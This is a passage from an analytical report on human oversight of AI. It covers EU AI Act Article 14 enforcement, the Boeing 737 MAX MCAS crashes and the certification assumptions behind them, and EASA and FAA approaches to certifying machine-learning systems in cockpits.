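National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. The AI Office has sole responsibility if the same company or corporate group developed both the tool and the general-purpose model it is built on, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. In July, the European Union gave the Office the power to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the Office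 supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26, such as the duty to assign oversight to competent people. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

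A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, while one with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. That might not be much more than the cost of a proper trial with recruiters, so losing the right to sell its only product probably matters more to the smaller company. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For the larger company, that would be almost €1.4 million a day.

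No authority has yet enforced Article 14, because it does not apply until 2 December 2027. Once it does, a breach may be hard to prove. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a penalty, but deployers usually have to keep their logs for only six months. The Office can order a company to preserve its data, but this helps only if it suspects a breach before the logs are deleted. A retailer could lawfully delete the record of how long its recruiter looked at each application long before anyone asked to see it.

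## What did the 737 MAX reveal about the limits of aviation's approach?

Section 25.1302 had applied in the United States for almost four years when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes an automatic function trimmed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up, roughly the reverse of what happened at Nagoya. Section 25.1302, which grew out of Nagoya, was among the MAX's requirements, but nobody had applied it to that function.

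### Two crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the stabiliser nose-down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

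The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both accidents. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during take-off, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and heights. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began trimming the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up each time but did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people aboard died.

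A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual emphasising the switches that disconnect the stabiliser trim motor. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight data suggest that they later reconnected the motor. MCAS then trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

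### A rule on the list but not in use

In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the FAA had approved the MAX's flight controls. The FAA had convened the review with specialists from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff. The official record of the MAX's certification basis listed section 25.1302 without exceptions but noted exceptions for about 40 other rules, so a reader would have concluded that 25.1302 covered the whole aircraft. In practice, Boeing and the FAA had applied it only partially, apparently just to some of the changes. Boeing had applied for approval in June 2012, a year before the American rule took effect, so 25.1302 was probably one of the later requirements that the company chose to meet.

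Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply with section 25.1302, and nobody designed a human factors trial for it. Boeing's engineers did not consider it novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the two versions differed enough to make the 737 MAX version novel. Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 without updating the formal safety assessment.

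The FAA was poorly placed to notice problems with MCAS. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that made decisions on the FAA's behalf. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that to the unit too. Descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents, and different FAA groups heard about different parts of the system.

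Section 25.1302 lets an applicant assume that pilots are trained on the equipment, but that assumption was false for MCAS from the start. In early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the function.

A proper trial would probably have exposed the problem. Three crews met the fault on these flights, and all three struggled. Even if the fault had defeated only half of all crews, a trial with three crews would have had an 88% chance of revealing it. But the trial would have had to simulate a failed sensor and every alert it sets off.

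### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker and caused disagreements between the two speed displays and between the two altitude displays. The pilots therefore had only the stabiliser movement to diagnose.

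The company relied on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB found consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can override it with the normal controls | Neither crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level |
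| Pilots act at once to trim away heavy control forces | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement |
| Pilots follow the procedure they have memorised | The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches before restoring the trim |

On this basis Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, since the pilots would restore the trim after each. That conclusion follows from the third assumption, but the assumption was wrong about pilots, and it left Boeing with no reason to worry about 20 activations in a row.

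### Four seconds to respond

Under FAA guidance, test pilots should wait before correcting a deliberately introduced fault, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need, usually one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. Manufacturers turned this testing convention into a design assumption, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome.

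On the Ethiopian flight, the first movement lasted nine seconds, which at that rate is about 2.4 degrees. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after it stopped. By then about 12 seconds had passed since it started, three times the assumed delay.

The reviewers found no study that supported the FAA's figures. They cited several that pointed the other way:

- In FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.
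- A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumed, even for events the pilots expected.

The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Automation is now more reliable, so pilots have less reason to watch it closely, and automation can hide a developing fault. Yet manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so they could use the standard figure without evidence.

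A fixed delay is reasonable in a test flight because it stops a test pilot who knows which fault is coming from reacting unrealistically fast, and it lets regulators compare aircraft. But it doesn't measure how a surprised airline crew responds when the stick shaker activates. The same problem affected another test, of how the MAX handled when out of trim. Boeing allowed for three seconds of stabiliser movement at 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS could move the stabiliser a third faster.

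In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then every other manufacturer of large aircraft certified in the United States, to consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect the pilots' response. It also wanted the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it wanted the FAA to set standards for systems that help pilots decide which of several alerts to deal with first, and then to require such systems. A study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

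### The exemption from modern crew-alerting rules

Section 25.1322, the American rule on cockpit alerts, requires alerts that pilots can easily notice and understand, even when several occur together. The FAA used an exception in the changed product rule to exempt the MAX from parts of the current version. This also limited how section 25.1302 applied to the MAX, because the two rules depend on each other.

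Boeing's other models show alerts in order of urgency, with a message on a central screen that identifies the fault. On the 737, warning lights at the top of the instrument panel alert pilots, who then look for details among the switches and lights overhead. Boeing argued that keeping the old system would avoid confusing pilots who moved between the MAX and the previous generation of 737s. That concern is legitimate, but Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with the older model, which was not true of the Ethiopian first officer. Some MAX customers, including Air Canada, had not bought a 737 before.

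MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, examined the exemption in an assessment that the FAA commissioned. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10* (2022) reports that MITRE called the FAA's decision "inherently flawed" and the exemption "a critical link" in the events leading to the accidents. Boeing had estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. MITRE doubted this estimate, noting that the sum could pay for an entirely new aircraft, and concluded that the FAA had no effective way to check it. Boeing had also argued that it fixed the specific problem after each of three earlier fatal 737 crashes in which alerting was a factor, but MITRE saw this record as evidence that the company was patching an inadequate system.

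MITRE went further and argued that a new alerting system would have required simulator training for pilots anyway. Boeing would then have had no reason to play down MCAS to avoid such training, and FAA engineers might have found its flaws. This is plausible, but nobody can verify it, and each step makes the conclusion less certain. The stronger criticism is the narrower one that the exemption left pilots with an older alerting system and that Boeing, in its safety tests, never checked how they would cope with several of its alerts at once.

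MITRE opposed a proposal to make manufacturers completely recertify old designs after a set number of years, because it found no evidence that updated designs were less safe than new ones and estimated the extra cost at about $750 million per aircraft type. It preferred to have the FAA identify safety-critical features and negotiate how to treat each one. An FAA engineer objected that managers could then bargain over decisions that engineers should make.

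### The redesign

Boeing's 2020 redesign relied much less on the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The FAA (2020) required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. When a review found another very rare computer fault that required a prompt response, Boeing added a monitor to detect it and shut off the faulty commands.

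This time the FAA delegated no decisions about MCAS and spent more than 60,000 hours on the work. It applied section 25.1302 to the redesign, but again only "at the level of change", meaning to the modified functions rather than the entire cockpit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had wanted a broader scope, although the trials looked at how the changes worked with the rest of the cockpit.

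Four airline crews, three American and one foreign, each flew at least four of the seven main scenarios in a simulator. One scenario was an angle-of-attack sensor breaking off during take-off. If every crew flew only four, an average of just over two crews tried each scenario. That is little evidence about any one failure, though Boeing also ran other trials with its own pilots and airline pilots. The small number of crews matters less than it would have for the original design, because the new design does not need pilots to respond quickly.

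The FAA left the alerting system largely unchanged, citing more than 170 million flight hours on the previous generation of 737s. Some foreign authorities wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. FAA pilots tried this in simulators and could not reach the breaker while properly strapped in and attending to their other duties, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could silence the shaker but create new hazards that the crew did not notice. The FAA rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about section 25.1302. This time the agency tested what pilots would do with a procedure before deciding on it, a step missing from the original approval.

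### Reforms since the crashes

Congress passed a certification reform law in December 2020. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which incorporates the law, requires the FAA to independently review a manufacturer's proposals for pilot training. A manufacturer may not offer buyers rebates linked to the amount of training until the FAA has set the training requirements. The law also provides for reports to the FAA when someone interferes with company staff who act on the agency's behalf. This provision responds to the international reviewers' finding of signs of undue pressure on such staff at Boeing.

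The law will also require the FAA, before it certifies a new or amended airliner design, to confirm that the manufacturer used realistic assumptions about pilots' reaction times, based on tests, analysis or other technical evidence. This requirement takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to publish revised guidance on reaction times by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the agency met that target, but guidance alone would not bring the requirement into force.

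Progress on methods has also been slow. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) noted that there was still no official guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a safety assessment, and recommended that the industry write its own method. GAMA wanted tests to include the combined effects of a failure across the cockpit, even in parts the manufacturer had not changed. In 2022, EASA had published a memo on human factors in these assessments, and GAMA has since issued its own guides to analysing errors and choosing test pilots.

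The FAA's rule on system safety assessments took even longer. An advisory group proposed changes in 2001, but the FAA did not adopt a new rule until August 2024. The international reviewers had complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The new rule standardises how manufacturers assess failures in aircraft systems, including flight controls, but does not set a response time for pilots.

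Congress compromised on alerting. The 2020 law would have stopped the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Boeing's largest MAX model, the 737-10, was going to miss that deadline, so Congress exempted designs whose makers had applied before the law passed. In return, every MAX must eventually have an additional, calculated measure of the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA had considered the second feature unnecessary in 2020. It will presumably let pilots silence the warnings without using an awkward circuit breaker.

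Airlines have three years to modify existing aircraft after the FAA certifies the 737-10. The FAA had not yet certified it when it published *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* in December 2025. The deadline will therefore fall more than ten years after the Lion Air crash, although Boeing can supply the changes sooner.

In 2026 EASA proposed an update to its rule and guidance on crew alerting. The update is one of 20 items in a routine revision limited to subjects that EASA considers mature and uncontroversial, so it is unlikely to require major changes to existing designs.

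### A narrow lesson for AI

The 737 MAX shows that a sound rule can fail when it relies on an untested assumption about what a person will do. Suppose the provider of the benefits software rates a wrongful refusal as a low risk because it assumes a caseworker will catch it. That assumption affects how accurate the system has to be and whether the provider adds another safeguard. If the caseworker rarely catches such errors, the decisions about accuracy and safeguards will be wrong too, even if the engineers reasoned carefully from the assumption.

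The provider could repeat Boeing's mistake even if it measured how well people catch errors. In a quiet trial, testers who know they are looking for wrong refusals might catch 80% of them. That figure would help the provider compare two screens, but it would not predict how many wrong refusals staff would catch in a busy office, where the same screen also shows fraud warnings, missing documents and overdue cases.

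The parallel is weak. MCAS was a fixed set of instructions acting on a false reading, and it contained no AI. The pilots had seconds or minutes to save the aircraft, and before the first crash they did not know MCAS existed, whereas a caseworker knows there is a system to check and may have days. Boeing also did not assess the original version of MCAS under section 25.1302, so the crashes are weak evidence of how well that section works when a manufacturer applies it fully.

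Boeing's repair would also be harder to copy. Boeing could compare two sensors that measured the same angle, but the benefits office has no second reading, and another AI system trained on similar records might make the same mistake.

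## What happens when AI is used in aviation itself?

Suppose an aircraft maker installs a camera system that uses machine learning to spot other aircraft, marks them on a cockpit display, and suggests a turn if one comes too close. Section 25.1302 would apply to it, because pilots would use it to fly the aircraft. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not apply directly, even though failing to spot an aircraft could lead to a collision that kills hundreds of people.

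### The route through aviation law

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups. Medical device law is in Section A, so a company that puts high-risk AI into a medical device must generally meet the Act's requirements itself. Aviation law is in Section B, where very little of the Act applies. The most important provision for aviation is Article 108, which applies to lawmakers rather than manufacturers. It requires the European Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 of the Act into account, including Article 14 on human oversight, when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft maker therefore has to provide for human oversight of AI only as far as aviation rules require it.

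The July 2026 amendments kept this arrangement. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) adds the same instruction to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, which concern pilots, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Article 108 already covered aircraft design. The lawmakers called the change a technical correction, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide, describes it as narrow. The instruction has applied since 27 July 2026, about two years before the Act's own requirements for AI in products.

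The same law moved machinery into Section B, but on stricter terms. For machinery, the Commission must write AI requirements that reflect the Act's own and give a consistent level of protection, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it only has to take the Act's requirements "into account", with no deadline, so it could consider Article 14 and still adopt something weaker. The amendments do not change aviation's existing system of design approval.

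The Commission does not have to consider Article 26, which requires overseers to have competence, authority and support. The existing rules on airlines and crew training would have to cover these.

The amendments also let member states permit real-world testing of such AI, to check it against Articles 8 to 15. A state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. So a manufacturer could gather evidence about human oversight before any aviation rule requires it.

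### Levels of AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness", written in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. They are general, so a second proposal has to connect them to the rules for specific areas of aviation, such as aircraft, airlines and aerodromes.

EASA classifies an AI system by how it shares work with people. The table shows the levels that EASA (2026) set out for Asian and Pacific regulators. Its examples come from *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the proposal on the drone blog 120magl. The description of Levels 3A and 3B comes from Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

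| Level | What the AI does | Example | In the 2025 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Weather radar enhanced by AI | Yes |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggestions for a better route | Yes |
| 2A | Takes decisions or actions under a person's direction | Supervised autopilot adjustments | Yes |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person who supervises it | Handling several air traffic control tasks | Yes |
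| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | n/a | No |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | n/a | No |

The traffic camera would be at Level 1B because it suggests a turn and leaves the pilots to make it. If it turned the aircraft itself under their supervision, it would move to Level 2.

Level 3B is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override a system, but the weak wording of Article 108 may still allow it. EASA (2026) began exploring Level 3 in June, in a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper on AI, and expects some Level 3 systems to operate with the human user absent or in another place. The paper is guidance rather than a proposed rule, and comments closed on 12 August.

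### From Article 14 to the cockpit

The proposal's specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, calls for explanations that operators can use, situational awareness shared by the person and the system, flexible division of tasks, and error management. Three of Article 14's requirements can be linked through this specification to evidence that a maker of the traffic camera might offer. The trials below are illustrations adapted from manufacturers' existing cockpit tests.

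Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output. EASA turns this into "operational explainability", which means giving users the information they need about the system's purpose, limits and outputs, at a level that suits the situation. A pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision can't read a list of reasons. A box drawn around the other aircraft in the camera image may be enough, since the pilot can then look for it through the window. To test this, the manufacturer could give crews both correct and false alerts and record whether the crews can tell the difference in time.

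**Automation bias.** Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors. It fits better there, because an applicant could meet an ethics objective with a well-written statement, but human factors specialists will want to see what pilots do. EASA advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". A simulator session could test this by having the camera miss a plainly visible aircraft after an hour of accurate alerts. If crews have stopped looking out of the window by then, the claim that they will catch the camera's misses is false.

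For intervention, pilots must be able to reject the suggested turn, which is simple to build. Error management requires more because it also covers users' own mistakes, which Article 14 does not. A pilot who accidentally dismisses an alert should be able to see that it has gone and bring it back. The manufacturer could include that mistake in a scenario and watch whether crews recover.

EASA's ethics objectives also cover the risk of de-skilling, a long-standing worry in aviation that Article 14 does not mention.

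### The rest of the evidence

Besides addressing human factors, an applicant must define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, and show that the training, validation and test data represent those conditions. EASA told Halldale that it also expects traceable data, independence between the data sets and quality checks. Once the system is in service, the organisation must track measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use.

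The amount of evidence required depends on the risk. According to 120magl, the proposal grades hazards from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and assigns assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. An automated taxiing system might pose an H3 hazard and need AL3, with rigorous testing and a fallback procedure. The scale presumably starts at AL2 because the strictest level would apply to systems that the proposal excludes.

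### What the proposal leaves out

Besides Level 3, the blog lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning while in use
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools for verification whose results no person independently checks

EASA has confirmed that it is limiting how critical an AI system may be and does not allow learning during operation. Engineers would retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version as a documented change. Waller's slides list large language models as an example of hybrid AI, so the proposal would apparently exclude a language model whose mistakes could seriously endanger an aircraft.

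Excluding catastrophic failures is sensible but depends on someone rating the severity correctly. Boeing underrated the danger of MCAS because it assumed pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation. The maker of an AI system could make the same assumption, and the proposal would then cover a system it should exclude. The applicant therefore has to test the human role before relying on the severity rating.

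EASA's treatment of AI tools has a similar weakness. Xcert AI, a system shown at its AI conference in September, helps engineers work through certification requirements. EASA accepts that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is reasonable if the engineer works out the answer separately, but much less reassuring if the engineer reads 200 plausible findings and approves them, as most of the programmers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

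### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the idea behind Level 2. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. It also fears that a system outside its operational domain may stop giving answers or make them up without telling the crew. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that the association argued publicly for human control in a joint paper with the international pilots' federation.

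The pilots' association also wants control over the data used to train such systems. It demands collective consent, a ban on punitive or commercial use, and compensation for the professionals who produced the data. These demands are partly about pay and privacy, but they also matter for safety, because pilots who fear that recordings will be used against them may be less willing to share data on near misses, the most useful data for training a model.

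Taken literally, the association's demand for sole human authority would treat AI more strictly than existing automation. Airliners already have functions that act before a pilot decides anything, such as the protection that added thrust at Nagoya. The association also asks that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on giving it authority. Its stronger argument is that pilots can learn what triggers a conventional protection but may have no way to learn what triggers a trained model's actions.

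EASA has not yet answered the formal comments. In statements to Halldale, it promised human oversight, explainability and limits on criticality, which partly addresses the pilots' concerns, but it has not given up Level 2. Mitchell says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If he is right, the disputed systems are almost a decade away, although cockpit rules written now could shape what manufacturers build.

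### Waiting for the second proposal

Comments on the first proposal were originally due by 10 February 2026, but the comment period closed in March. When AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared on 10 September, EASA had not yet issued its replies or the second proposal, which it had planned for 2026.

That proposal will matter more to aircraft makers because it will determine which existing rules the AI specifications attach to. EASA expects the project to amend all related certification specifications, along with the rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes. CS-25, which contains the European version of section 25.1302, is an obvious candidate. EASA could write the AI requirements into its guidance on that section, or leave applicants to work out how two sets of human factors requirements fit together. Adding them to the guidance would be better, since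 pilots use AI and other cockpit systems together.

Manufacturers are already working on AI systems. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first use will probably be runway overrun alerting and the next traffic detection. Both can begin by warning pilots, which keeps them at the lower levels.

### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for the FAA to carry into aviation rules. In a July 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned to work within existing aviation requirements as far as possible, start with lower-risk uses, and extend its methods as it gained experience. It distinguished "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA makes the same distinction by banning learning during operation.

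EASA and the FAA describe the human role differently. EASA writes of cooperation, collaboration and human-AI teaming. The FAA wanted to treat AI as a tool rather than describe it as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. The FAA's language makes it clearer who is responsible for a failure. EASA's AI levels are more useful to a designer because they show how the human factors work should increase as the system takes over more of the task.

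An applicant in the United States may have fewer AI requirements to meet but less certainty about what evidence will be enough. The main aviation standards groups for AI, EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34, are working together, which should help. Practice may still differ under a shared standard, as regulators found with section 25.1302.

### Can a trained model be predictable?

Section 25.1302 requires behaviour that is "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew. For conventional equipment, engineers specify what the system should do, break this into detailed requirements, and check the software against each one. EASA acknowledges that such requirements may not fully describe a machine-learned system, because its behaviour also comes from its data. For example, nobody can list every pixel pattern that means "aircraft".

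Testing alone cannot make up for that at the highest level of safety. The proposal counts a hazard as "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a single failure, almost 18 times the flying experience of the previous generation of 737s. Applicants avoid the most extreme version of this problem because systems whose failure could be catastrophic are excluded, but less severe hazards can still require more testing than is feasible.

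EASA's answer is to accept statistical evidence within stated conditions, supported by controls on how engineers trained the model. The conditions matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose the traffic camera detects 99% of aircraft in its test images. Only 2% of those images show haze, in which it detects 60%, so it must be detecting about 99.8% in clear air. At an airport where half the flights encounter haze, it would detect only about 80%:

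0.5 × 99.8% + 0.5 × 60% ≈ 80%

In haze, the same model misses one aircraft in five instead of one in a hundred. The manufacturer could exclude haze from the operational domain, but the crew would then need to know when the air is too hazy for the camera. If the system detects haze and warns them, that detector needs testing as well.

Freezing the model makes it predictable in a more limited sense. In a suitably built system, the same image will produce the same output every time, so engineers can reproduce a failure and investigators can examine it. This helps pilots less, because no two approaches look exactly alike and a small change in the image may change the output.

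This may be good enough for the traffic camera. Section 25.1302 concerns a system's behaviour as pilots perceive it, and pilots already use sensors that sometimes miss things. A regulator could reasonably accept the camera if an alert always has the same meaning, the display shows when the camera is unavailable, and crews in trials keep looking outside. Pilots would know that the camera misses some aircraft and what to do about it, even though they could not predict which ones.

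A cockpit adviser is a harder case. FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's conference, is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions and the crew can trace the software's reasoning. A good explanation may help a crew judge the advice they were given, but they cannot learn from it what the system would advise if the weather changed slightly.

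The answer may also depend on the regulator. The FAA's guidance on section 25.1302 still calls for pilots to know why a system is doing what it does, while EASA's does not. A machine-learning system that advises pilots could meet EASA's guidance with a clear display, but to meet the FAA's, its maker would also have to show that the displayed explanation is the real reason for the advice.
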